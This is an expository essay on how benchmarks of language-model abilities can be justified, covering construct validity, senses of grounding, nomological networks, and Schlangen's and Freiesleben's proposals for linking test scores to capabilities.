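# Grounding and the Nomological Network: Linking Tests of Machine Language Ability to the Capabilities They Measure

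## Constructs, tests and three uses of the word grounding

Researchers judge language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely by their test scores. Many of the tests are named after an ability, such as reading comprehension, reasoning or language understanding. Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so testers need an argument to get from a model's answers to a claim about its ability. Psychologists and educational testers have long worked on such arguments for tests of people, and AI researchers have recently begun to borrow their vocabulary.

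The computational linguist Schlangen (2023) uses two examples in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, the second of which is adapted here. In the first, a model reads a short encyclopedia passage on Barq's, an American soft drink, which mentions that the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. Asked whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product, the model answers "No". In the second, a household robot is helping someone assemble flat-packed furniture. The robot picks up a screw, the person says "no, the other one", and the robot puts the screw back and takes a different one. In Schlangen's version, the robot says this to a person puzzling over a screw.

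Neither response alone shows whether the machine understood anything. A reader who understood the passage would answer "No", but so would a model that ignored the passage and answered correctly because the fact was in its training text. A coin toss would also be right half the time. The robot's response depends on more, because "the other one" doesn't name an object. The robot has to work out which objects are relevant, which of them it is holding and what the job requires, and the "no" rejects something it did rather than something it said. But if there are only two screws on the table, a robot that simply swaps whatever it is holding would do just as well.

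### Models, benchmarks and scores

In AI, a language model is a machine-learning system that has learned to predict the next word in a text. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that "large" refers to the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The largest models have billions of parameters, possibly trillions. Developers usually train such a model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and many models now take images as well as text.

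A construct is an attribute, such as shyness or language understanding, that people can't observe directly and instead infer from behaviour. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which a tester can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, while the share of questions in a particular algebra textbook that a system answers correctly is a criterion.

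A capability is a construct, an ability that people ascribe to a model and assume will show across many tasks. Freiesleben (2026) observes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that people understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person. A person who reasons well can presumably handle both a complicated legal case and a number puzzle, and probably has a decent memory too. Anyone who hears that a model can reason will expect a similar range of behaviour from it, most of which nobody has tested.

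A benchmark is a fixed set of test items or activities, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the mathematics benchmark GSM8K into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is what its makers want to measure, multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the answer key.

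The score comes out of simple arithmetic. In Freiesleben's example an item is the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, which the test-taker has to continue. The answer 21 gets an error of 0 and any other answer an error of 1. If e₁ to eₙ are the errors on n items, then

mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

and accuracy is one minus the mean error. A model that gets 15 of 20 items right has a mean error of 0.25 and an accuracy of 75%.

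This calculation does not refer to reasoning, and the resulting number can be a poor sign of it. Kearns mentions contamination, where the test items were in the training data and the model may simply recall the answers. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and models' scores can shift drastically when a tester changes only the names in an arithmetic problem.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the named construct. This definition follows the professional standards for educational and psychological testing. It treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so the same score can support one claim but not another. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its results are reasonable evidence that it can also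 solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, and the contest problems provide little evidence of either.

### Kinds of validity

Several kinds of evidence can support a reading, and each has its own name. Suppose a test consists of passages like the one about Barq's, each with a yes-or-no question, and its makers call it a test of understanding English.

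A test has face validity if it appears to capture the construct. Answering questions about a text looks like understanding it, unlike Schlangen's counterexample of counting how often the letter "o" occurs in the text. He adds that intuition soon stops being helpful, because it is hard to know what to think of a model that answers some questions well and others bizarrely badly.

Content validity is the extent to which a test's items represent all the important parts of the construct. For example, understanding English includes following a request and taking a hint, but yes-or-no questions on encyclopedia passages require neither. When a test leaves out important parts of its construct, testers call this construct underrepresentation.

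To assess criterion validity, the tester compares the scores with an outside standard that people already trust or can observe directly. If a firm uses language models to sort customer letters, the standard might be how often each model sends a letter to the wrong department. The passage test has criterion validity for that purpose to the extent that its scores predict those mistakes. Bean and colleagues group criterion validity with the two correlational kinds below, while Salaudeen and colleagues list it separately.

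Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the settings in which people ordinarily use the ability. Questions about a passage resemble a university entrance exam, which is a real setting, but they are very different from the conversation between people assembling a wardrobe.

Convergent and discriminant validity both rest on correlations, which a tester can compute once a group of models has taken the same tests. Convergent validity is evidence that measures of the same or related constructs correlate as expected. Models with high scores on the passage questions should tend to have high scores on a second reading test, say one in which they summarise passages. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of distinct constructs correlate less than measures of the same construct. Writing r for a correlation, a tester would hope to find

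r(passage questions, summaries) > r(passage questions, arithmetic).

If the two sides are equal, the passage test may be measuring something that has little to do with reading. Describing a result "as expected" requires a theory of which constructs go together. Measurement theorists call the relations in such a theory a nomological network.

### Situated language understanding

Even a reading test supported by all these kinds of evidence would leave out most of what the robot has to do. Situated language understanding means understanding language that agents use for a purpose, in a shared setting where they can act and respond.

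*On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) arranges uses of language along two dimensions. Interactivity is how much the listener can step in and influence what the speaker is saying. Shared context is what the two already have in common, from earlier dealings or from being in the same place. A small child's face-to-face conversation with a parent has a great deal of both, while an encyclopedia article has very little of either, so its writer has to include whatever the reader will need. When Schlangen wrote, the large general collections of language benchmarks all tested language of the encyclopedia kind.

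His furniture story has several features that such text seldom contains. The person sends the robot to fetch "the box cutter from the drawer in the other room", a phrase that refers to a particular object no earlier text has introduced. Going to get it is a sign of understanding. The robot calls back to ask which drawer, so understanding can be partial and can take more than one turn. The reply "No, the other one" is acceptable even though it lacks a verb. Later the person asks "can you pass me the torx?", which is a request phrased as a question. The robot hands the tool over and checks that "torx" is the word for it. If it understood, it ought to be able to use the word from then on.

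When a test asks about an isolated passage, the model answers once, nobody replies, and the next item is unrelated. In the assembly job, each turn depends on the previous turns and on how much of the work is done. Adding a description of the room to each test item would not reproduce this dependence, because in the job the test-taker's actions partly determine what happens next.

### Grounding as a link between words and things

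The robot has to connect "torx" with a piece of metal and make sure that it and the person agree on what the word means. Researchers call both of these "grounding", and they also use the word in a third sense.

Word-world grounding is the connection between expressions and the things they refer to. The usual starting point is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the psychologist Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Someone who already speaks another language might succeed with great difficulty by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thinks this is impossible for someone learning a first language. He thinks a computer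 program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, since the meaning people find in its output comes from them.

Harnad's own proposal starts from the senses. A system that can use sensory features to identify horses, without confusing them with mules or donkeys, has something to attach the word "horse" to. It can then learn more words through descriptions that use words it has already grounded. Whether a model trained only on text can have such connections is disputed.

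In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use the term "referential grounding" for the link between representations and the world, and distinguish it from four other notions of grounding. One of these is relational grounding, which is a word's connections to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried", and Harnad's dictionary contains many such connections.

### Grounding between speakers

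Conversational grounding is the process by which speakers establish that a listener has understood something and that it can count as shared. The participants' common ground is what they take to be mutually known or accepted. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate the process with a recorded exchange. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She answers no only after she has said "have a car?" and he has replied "yeah". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first spoke it.

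Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. After the presentation, a listener may have failed to notice that anyone spoke, noticed without hearing properly, heard the words correctly, or understood what the speaker meant. Barbara seems to have understood the first part of Alan's question but only heard the rest, so she went back to that part. Evidence of understanding can be an "uh huh" or a nod, an appropriate next turn such as an answer, or continued attention. The participants aim for a mutual belief, rather than certainty, that the listener has understood well enough for the current purpose. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion.

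Schlangen uses the term multimodal grounding for a combination of the two senses, in which a system resolves references to things in a perceived scene and interprets gestures and other non-verbal signals. For example, a robot does this when it identifies the screw someone is pointing at.

### Grounding a benchmark

Test designers use the word "grounding" in a sense that concerns the test itself. Schlangen wants benchmarks to be "explicitly grounded in (assumed) capabilities", which means naming a capability and giving reasons for thinking that the test items draw on it. Grounding in this sense need not involve perception or conversation. For example, the makers of a spelling test can ground it by stating what they take spelling ability to be and choosing the words accordingly.

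### How the field has used the word

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, have used the word "grounding" loosely. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) collected papers from 1980 to 2020 with terms for grounding in the title or abstract, and annotated each for its task, data and technique. They concluded that NLP researchers use the word for any linking of text to data or to a non-textual medium such as images. Cognitive scientists mean the process that Clark and Brennan describe.

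Chandu and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic grounding. In static grounding, a person might ask for a weather report, and the agent finds the answer in a database and phrases a reply. Both sides take the database for granted as common ground. In dynamic grounding, the agent may first have to ask what the person means, and the two go back and forth until they agree, before the agent looks anything up. Most of the research assumed static grounding. New data sets dealt mainly with images and other non-textual material, with no similar growth in interactive settings.

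Chandu and colleagues think the cognitive science definition includes the looser one. For measurement, it seems safer to keep the two apart, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, because it is possible to succeed at one without the other. In another of Clark and Brennan's recorded exchanges, one speaker reads out a book's identification number, "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says yes and the second says thanks. The number is now common ground, even if the listener has no idea which book it stands for. Conversely, a model could pick the right object out of a thousand photographs, each with a clear description, without ever having to ask what somebody meant. A high score on that test would be evidence about word-world or multimodal grounding, but not about how the model handles a misunderstanding.

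The two abilities may go together. Two people can connect the same word with different things, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, and then they have to sort out the reference in conversation. A tester can find out how far the abilities go together in a given set of models by measuring both. A high score on either kind of test does not show that the benchmark has a sound basis in a capability. That depends on the argument for the items, which the model's score does not strengthen or weaken.

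A benchmark's label is a poor guide to which sense of grounding it concerns. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) uses Harnad's term, symbol grounding, for a test in which models are prompted about an unknown word, "kluben", and have to construct a meaning for it. A model that does this well can relate a new word to words it already handles, which Harnad's learner could also do with the dictionary alone.

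## How a network of predicted relations defines a capability

The makers of a benchmark can name it after any ability, but the name doesn't help anyone check whether the benchmark measures that ability. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a psychologist should investigate before publishing a test, and its main innovation was the idea of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), two members of the committee, argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Testers can then find out what a score means by checking whether the predictions of those laws hold.

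### Constructs without a criterion

At the time, psychologists often validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion. That works when the criterion is the thing the tester cares about. An employer who doesn't care how well applicants handle blocks may still use a block test if it predicts job performance.

Checking a test against a criterion doesn't work when the criterion is no more trustworthy than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine psychologists who want to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing have a trait called compulsive rigidity. They use a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist found one patient easygoing, but the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, and this tipped the rating towards "rigid". Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. The psychologists could look for a better standard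 to check the ratings against, but then they would have to check that standard too.

Sometimes a test even replaces the criterion it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and a column of mercury mattered only because it tended to rise when things felt hotter. But observers agreed closely on the mercury's height, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually worked out a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. People now trust the thermometer over touch when the two disagree.

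People came to trust the thermometer because of a pattern of results, and Cronbach and Meehl want the same kind of support for psychological tests. In another of their imagined cases, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That result is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweating, but not for one who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Further results help to decide between the two explanations. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Patients with anxiety score higher on average than people without a diagnosis. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims,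 which is hard to explain if the test measures ambition.

### Laws, knots and threads

Cronbach and Meehl call the interlocking laws that make up a theory a nomological network. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* traces "nomological" to the Greek for "lawful". The laws can be statistical, so "anxious people usually sweat more under threat" counts as one. A law may connect two observable things, such as questionnaire answers and sweating, a construct and something observable, such as anxiety and sweating, or two constructs, such as anxiety and self-esteem.

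Only some of the laws have to involve observables. Several unobservable steps can lie between one observation and another, and a construct in the middle needs no test of its own. Suppose that sleep affects alertness, alertness affects attention, and attention affects scores on a proofreading test. A researcher can't observe alertness or attention but can compare hours of sleep with scores. If the relations are linear and sleep affects the scores only through this chain, then

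r(sleep, score) = r(sleep, alertness) × r(alertness, attention) × r(attention, score).

If the correlation at each step is 0.6, the researcher should expect a correlation of about 0.22 between sleep and scores. Data can contradict predictions that involve the construct in the middle, though each extra step weakens the expected correlation and makes it harder to detect.

A network also lets researchers treat very different procedures as measures of the same thing. Physicists can't measure the temperature of the sun the same way they measure the temperature of a gas in a room, but their theory connects both procedures to one quantity.

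Freiesleben traces this picture to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who in 1952 described a scientific theory as a network in which theoretical terms are the knots and the laws and logical relations between them are the threads. On this view, observations anchor the network, but the meaning of a term such as "anxiety" depends on how those laws and relations connect it to other terms.

Philosophers of Hempel's school also had a more formal version, which Lutz (2024) describes in *On Hempel on Hempel*. In it, a theory T consists of a set C of formulas whose terms have no meaning yet and a set R of correspondence rules, which connect those terms with words that people already understand (T = C ∪ R). Hempel gave up this view in lectures that began in 1965. Lutz argues that Hempel misdescribed his own earlier work when he criticised it, and that the view he replaced it with was the same on most of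 the disputed points. If Lutz is right, Hempel's change of mind is a weak argument against networks.

Cronbach and Meehl accept that psychological networks are much rougher than anything Hempel had in mind. They discuss one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Psychologists developed the scale from the answers of patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high, as predicted. It is very hard to describe observable behaviour in a way that covers both groups, but a clinician with a sketchy theory of the personality behind the scale could have predicted both results. A sketchy theory leaves the construct vague, however, and Cronbach and Meehl say that psychologists will know precisely what anxiety is only when they know all the laws about it.

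New results can change what the name of a capability means. Suppose an investigator finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle turns out to correlate with the same tests, even though the examiner gives the instructions in mime. The investigator now has to rethink what "intelligence" refers to.

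Testers have to publish their network along with their scores. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a test measures aggressiveness.

Even with an agreed network, Cronbach and Meehl want an estimate of how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for, rather than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid". Their example is a test of creativity, where the theory treats creativity as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity, which leaves at most 84% that does. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then creativity tentatively accounts for at least 0.60², or 36%. More studies would narrow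 this range.

### Four steps from a theory to a benchmark

Freiesleben thinks Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models better than its two main rivals. The measurement theorists Messick and Kane ask whether evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score, but he thinks this gives too little help in saying what reasoning is. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) requires that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores, which he considers hard to defend for language models. Freiesleben turns Cronbach and Meehl's account into a four-step procedure: specify the network, build tests for tasks, check the correlations and resolve any conflicts.

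Benchmark makers often start by collecting items for "reasoning" as a whole, and tend to use whatever data they can get. Freiesleben wants them to write down the network first, so that they can see which parts of the construct a test would leave out. For reasoning, he borrows a network from psychology, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing number sequences, solving logical syllogisms and planning a search with several steps. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which explains why people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. No test measures *g* directly, so it is linked to the data only through the abilities and tasks below it.

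The network also contains signed relations between abilities. Freiesleben's diagram has a plus sign between reasoning and working memory, because studies of people lead him to expect a positive correlation. A tilde (~) between reasoning and emotional intelligence stands for independence.

Those two signs are hard to combine with a general factor at the top. If *g* is all that connects two abilities, their correlation is the product of their correlations with *g*. Two abilities that correlate with *g* at 0.8 and 0.6 would then correlate with each other at 0.48. Emotional intelligence can therefore be independent of reasoning only if it lies outside *g* or has almost no correlation with it. A tester who adopts both the general factor and the tilde needs to say which of these holds. A tester can also leave out the general factor, since Freiesleben makes it an optional part of the first step.

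The next step is to build a benchmark for each task. For sequence continuation, this means choosing a representative range of sequences and justifying both the items and the way of counting errors. Freiesleben also asks for concurrent validity, which means that two independently built benchmarks of the same task should correlate strongly. If they don't, at least one is measuring something else. A firm that wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms also needs criterion validity for that job.

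Only then does the tester compute a score for reasoning, as a weighted average of the task scores:

reasoning = w₁ × sequences + w₂ × syllogisms + w₃ × planning.

With equal weights, a model that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three tasks has the same average, 0.6, as a model that scores 0.6 on all three. The average doesn't show this difference, and an average could be calculated even if the tasks were unrelated.

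The tester computes scores for all the models on a leaderboard and checks whether the correlations between those scores have the signs the network predicts. If reasoning correlates with emotional intelligence when the network doesn't predict it, for example, the reasoning benchmark may be measuring an ability that isn't part of the construct. Freiesleben also counts it as a mismatch when a model scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. One such model is weak evidence, though, because a positive correlation across fifty models can hold despite a few exceptions.

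If the correlations fit the predictions, the tester can conclude that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to the chosen network. If they don't, the tester has to revise the network or the benchmarks and repeat the steps. Freiesleben starts from a theory of human abilities because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense, but he accepts that the right network for language models may be different.

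### A small network for conversational grounding

The same procedure can be tried on an ability closer to language use. The following network, an illustration not based on data, has four constructs.

Conversational grounding has two tests. In the blocks test, a scripted partner tells the model how to lay out coloured blocks, and some instructions fit more than one block. The model earns a point each time it queries an ambiguous instruction or carries out a clear one without a query. In the codes test, the partner dictates booking codes with some characters missing, and the model has to obtain the full code and confirm it.

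Memory for discourse is the ability to keep track of what people have said. In its test, the model reads the transcript of a finished conversation and answers questions about what the speakers agreed. Partner modelling is the ability to work out what someone else knows. In its test, the model reads stories in which a character misses an event and has to predict what that character will expect. In the test of word-world grounding, the model reads a clear description and has to pick the matching photograph.

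| Scores compared | Prediction | Reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and codes | Strong + | Both should depend on conversational grounding | A weak correlation, which would cast doubt on the link from grounding to at least one of its tests |
| Blocks and transcripts | + | A correction such as "no, the other one" makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier turns | No correlation, which would cast doubt on the link between grounding and memory |
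| Blocks and stories | + | Whether to ask depends partly on what the partner knows | No correlation, which would cast doubt on the link between grounding and partner modelling |
| Blocks and photographs | Weaker than blocks and transcripts | Clear descriptions leave nothing for the speakers to sort out | An equal or stronger correlation, which would cast doubt on the separation of the two kinds of grounding |

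The last prediction compares two correlations instead of requiring one to be zero, because a larger or better-trained model may do better on every test, including tests of unrelated abilities. For the same reason, predicting only that a correlation will be positive is weak. Any positive correlation satisfies that prediction, however small, so a pair of unrelated tests would pass about half the time by chance. In an article on making psychological theories more formal, Eronen and Romeijn report a long-standing complaint that verbal, loosely worded theories give imprecise predictions and are hard to refute. A tester can reduce the problem by predicting a range for a correlation, or an ordering of several, before seeing the scores.

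Suppose the blocks test correlates at 0.75 with codes, 0.50 with transcripts and 0.20 with photographs, but only 0.05 with stories. The first three results match the predictions, so the blocks test is probably not the reason the fourth prediction failed. The stories may be a bad test of partner modelling, or conversational grounding may need partner modelling less than the network implies.

To find out, the tester could build another test of partner modelling, in which the model describes an object to a listener who can't see part of the table. If scores on this new test correlate well with the blocks scores, the stories seem to be a poor test of partner modelling. If they correlate well with the stories scores but not with the blocks scores, the tester has a reason to remove or weaken the link between grounding and partner modelling.

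### Whether relations can single out one construct

In this network, memory and conversational grounding help to define each other. These definitions would be circular if the constructs were connected only to one another, and the tester would be in the same position as Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary. Cronbach and Meehl avoid this by requiring some of the laws to involve observables. Each construct in the example has at least one test, and anyone can give the tests and compute the correlations.

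If a link to memory is part of what "conversational grounding" means, it is also unclear how a result could count against that link. Papineau (1996), following the philosopher Quine, describes the general problem. There seems to be no way to separate the assumptions that define a theoretical term from those that state facts about it, and this threatens to make the term imprecise. A tester can tolerate some imprecision because the claim at risk is about the tests. However the network defines grounding, it remains an open question whether actual models' scores on the blocks and transcript tests correlate. If they don't, at least one of the tests fails to measure the construct as defined, or nothing in these models fits the definition.

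Borsboom and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which Freiesleben quotes. They write that few if any theoretical terms in psychology "can be unambiguously identified" by their relations, because too many different things have the same ones.

The problem has a counterpart in logic. An explicit definition settles exactly what a term applies to. Suppe argues in *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?* that a theory with correspondence rules usually rules out only some interpretations of its terms. In an example adapted from one of his formulas, all we know about the property P is that every object either has P or is both red and round. P must then apply to a blue cube, but it may or may not apply to a red ball, so two people could use "P" for different properties without either contradicting the theory.

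The blocks network leaves such a gap because a general habit of carefulness could produce all four predicted results. A careful model would check an unclear instruction, ask for the missing characters, read a transcript closely and consider what a character in a story has seen. Matching a clear description to a photograph would require less care. The tester might therefore mistake carefulness for conversational grounding when interpreting the scores.

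Freiesleben replies by citing research on large collections of text, which suggests that people can characterise many terms by their relations to other terms. He also argues that psychologists' networks are sparse because of a practical obstacle: it is hard to give the same people tests of many different constructs. Testers of language models don't have this problem, because they can easily run more benchmarks on the same model.

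The research on text seems to offer weak support, because it concerns how people use a word like "reasoning" and doesn't show that any set of test scores belongs under that word. The argument that tests are easy to run is better. In the example, the tester could exclude one rival explanation of the blocks scores by adding a proofreading task with no conversational partner. If the scores reflect carefulness, they should correlate with proofreading about as strongly as with the codes test. If they reflect conversational grounding, the correlation with proofreading should be much weaker.

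To test a rival interpretation of the scores, researchers must first think of it and then find a test on which it predicts a different result. Running another hundred benchmarks adds nothing to the network until a theory predicts how their scores should relate. Extra tests also help little if scores on nearly all of them rise and fall together. A network can make an interpretation of the scores more specific than a label does, but it doesn't prove that no other interpretation fits.

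Schimmack observes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists use the term "construct validity" widely, but few follow Cronbach and Meehl's long-standing recommendation to quantify it with a nomological network. As a result, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben is therefore asking AI researchers to adopt a standard that most psychologists praise but rarely apply.

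### What to blame when a prediction fails

A prediction about test scores always depends on several assumptions at once:

if the network is right, and the tests measure its constructs, and the study was sound, then the scores will correlate.

When the scores don't correlate, the tester can conclude only that at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who raised it for theories in physics, and Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general.

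According to Cronbach and Meehl, a prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experimental design was unsuitable. Poor reliability alone can also cause a failure. If two constructs have a correlation of 0.6, and each test has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in its scores is noise, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.3.

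A second influence can hide a relation. Suppose some models ask questions at every opportunity. The habit lowers their scores on the blocks test, where needless queries count as errors, but raises their scores on the codes test, where asking again does no harm. The two scores could then be almost uncorrelated even though both depend on conversational grounding. Cronbach and Meehl allow for such exceptions and think a tester can check for one by measuring the interfering attribute separately. The possibility also weakens another of Freiesleben's replies to Borsboom. He argues that a real causal structure behind the scores would produce systematic correlations, so a fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. But in this example, a real cause would leave the two tests it affects almost uncorrelated.

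When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl use the earlier evidence to decide what to revise. The tester should give up the claim about the test if many varied results support the theory, and change the theory if the test has the better record. They think most cases in psychology fall in between, where a failed prediction shows only that the connection between theory and test is unreliable. After any revision the tester needs new data, because an altered theory will fit the results that prompted the change. Until those data are in, nobody should use the test for important decisions.

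Freiesleben thinks that testers of language models should often doubt the benchmark first, because AI researchers are only beginning to learn how to validate benchmarks carefully. Changing the network, by contrast, changes the meaning of the construct. A tester who deletes the link between reasoning and working memory is no longer measuring what CHC theorists call reasoning, though the leaderboard may still use that name.

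When a benchmark's correlations don't match the network's predictions, it is reasonable to guess that the benchmark is at fault, since contaminated items and wrong answer keys are common enough and a tester can look for them directly. But a tester who blamed the benchmark for every mismatch would protect the network from refutation. They would keep replacing benchmarks until the correlations came out right. Some replacements would fit by chance, and the surviving benchmarks would agree with the network because the tester had selected them for agreeing.

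The advice also assumes that the network is better supported than the benchmarks, which is doubtful for language models because the evidence for CHC theory comes from testing people. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, strong evidence from people doesn't entitle a tester to dismiss a bad result from models, for which the theory has little evidence so far. Freiesleben does say that CHC may need refinement, and his procedure allows testers to update the network as well as the benchmarks, but he doesn't say how many failures should lead them to update the network.

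A few conditions would keep testers from using this advice to dismiss every failed prediction. The tester should point to a fault in the benchmark that is evident apart from the failed prediction, such as leaked items or a poor correlation with another benchmark of the same task. Inspecting the benchmarks that gave the expected results just as closely would guard against favouring those that agree with the network. The tester should check a repaired benchmark with new items and, where possible, on models that played no part in the repair. If several independently built tests of conversational grounding agree with one another, and several tests of partner modelling do too, but the two groups still don't correlate, the tester should stop repairing benchmarks and change the network.

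## How a benchmark score is justified as evidence of a capability

A nomological network is a set of claims about how a capability should relate to other abilities and to test scores. Benchmark makers also have to justify their choice of items and explain why a high score on them is evidence of the capability. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, observed that NLP researchers mostly left this reasoning unstated. One group would introduce a language task with a dataset and a first model, and argue that the task was hard enough to make a good benchmark. Other groups would improve on the score, and then researchers would move on to another task. Few of them explained why higher scores were progress or what goal they were progress towards.

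### From a capability to a score

Schlangen sets out the missing reasoning as a series of steps. Researchers start with a capability that interests them and devise a task that seems to require it. They then collect a dataset of examples, run models on it and compute a score. Drawing a conclusion about the capability from the score requires reasoning back through these steps, and each step needs its own support.

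A language task, in Schlangen's sense, is a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions, with language on at least one side. An intensional description defines the task in words, usually with a notion it doesn't explain, such as "translation" or "is true of". An extensional definition is a set of examples, each pairing an input with a correct output. A benchmark usually gets its name from the verbal description, but a model's score depends only on the examples.

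To turn a description of a capability into test examples, researchers have to write instructions for the people who will produce the examples. Suppose the task is to recognise entailment, which holds between two sentences when the second follows from the first. The researchers might ask annotators whether the second sentence would normally fit any situation that the first describes well. This question is easier to answer than whether the first sentence entails the second, but it is slightly different.

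Schlangen separates two checks on the resulting dataset. To verify it, researchers check that each pair is correct according to the verbal description. To validate it, they argue that the pairs together are good examples of the task. A collection of giraffe photographs with accurate captions would pass the first check but would be a poor example of image description in general. Researchers have standard methods for verifying a dataset, but validation is much less formal.

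Verification can also fail because the description may not settle the right answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most English speakers in the US would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training examples which answer annotators usually give, and so outscore individual people who report their own judgement. In that case, a score above the human level partly reflects skill at predicting the majority answer.

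### The argument from shared capabilities

Let C_T be the set of capabilities that an agent must have to be good at task T, and let C_L be the set that competent language users have and use. Schlangen reconstructs the usual argument for a benchmark roughly as follows:

1. Being good at T requires every capability in C_T.
2. Competent language users have all of these capabilities and use them in language (C_T ⊆ C_L).
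3. Therefore, building a model that is good at T is progress towards modelling language competence.

The second step is easy to satisfy. C_T would be a subset of C_L even if it contained only one of a hundred capabilities in C_L, or none at all, so the argument establishes little until someone shows which capabilities the task requires.

The first step is the hardest to support. Schlangen notes that people may be unable to pick up the statistical patterns that a model can exploit. People may therefore need a capability for a task that a model can do without it, so a test that works well for people can fail for models. Interviews might show that every human test-taker reasoned their way to the answer, but not that a model did.

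The value of the argument also depends on how precisely researchers describe the capability. Saying that a task requires the ability to do that task is uninformative, because it is always true. Evidence can support a more specific claim, such as that the task requires the ability to work out a sentence's grammatical structure, because that claim could be false. Schlangen also wants researchers to state whether the task covers all of the capability or only part of it. Finally, the argument assumes that what a model learns about a capability from one task can help it with others, which training experiments would need to test.

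Even specialists may disagree about what belongs in C_T. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) compared what the makers of different benchmarks for the same task had written about the capabilities involved. For summarisation, the makers of XSum and CNN/Daily Mail both mentioned language understanding. XSum's makers also mentioned producing new wording and handling various subject areas, while CNN/Daily Mail's mentioned knowledge from outside the benchmark. The paper also surveyed 46 practitioners, most of them academics, who rated how clearly and consistently the field defines each of eight tasks. On a scale from 1 to 6, their ratings for entailment ranged from 2 to 6.

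A critic may therefore reject a benchmark that its makers built exactly as they intended, because the critic has a different set C_T in mind. Collecting data more carefully would not resolve that disagreement.

### Answering questions about pictures without the pictures

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as whether the elephant is sleeping. Researchers released the first large dataset for this task in 2015. They hoped it would require a wide range of capabilities, including recognising objects and activities and reasoning with common sense. Models soon proved able to get competitive scores without the pictures.

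Schlangen uses an imaginary dataset to explain how this can happen. The answer to every question in it is "yes" if the question mentions giraffes and "no" otherwise. A model that learned this pattern could answer every question from the words alone.

Every answer in such a dataset could be correct, so verification would not reveal the problem. The score would also be calculated correctly. The link between the dataset and the task fails, because the task is described as answering questions about a picture, but the examples can be answered without one. The score therefore doesn't support the claim that the model can recognise objects. Schlangen points out that this result counts first against the dataset, not necessarily against the task. Other researchers responded in 2017 with a less biased dataset for the same task.

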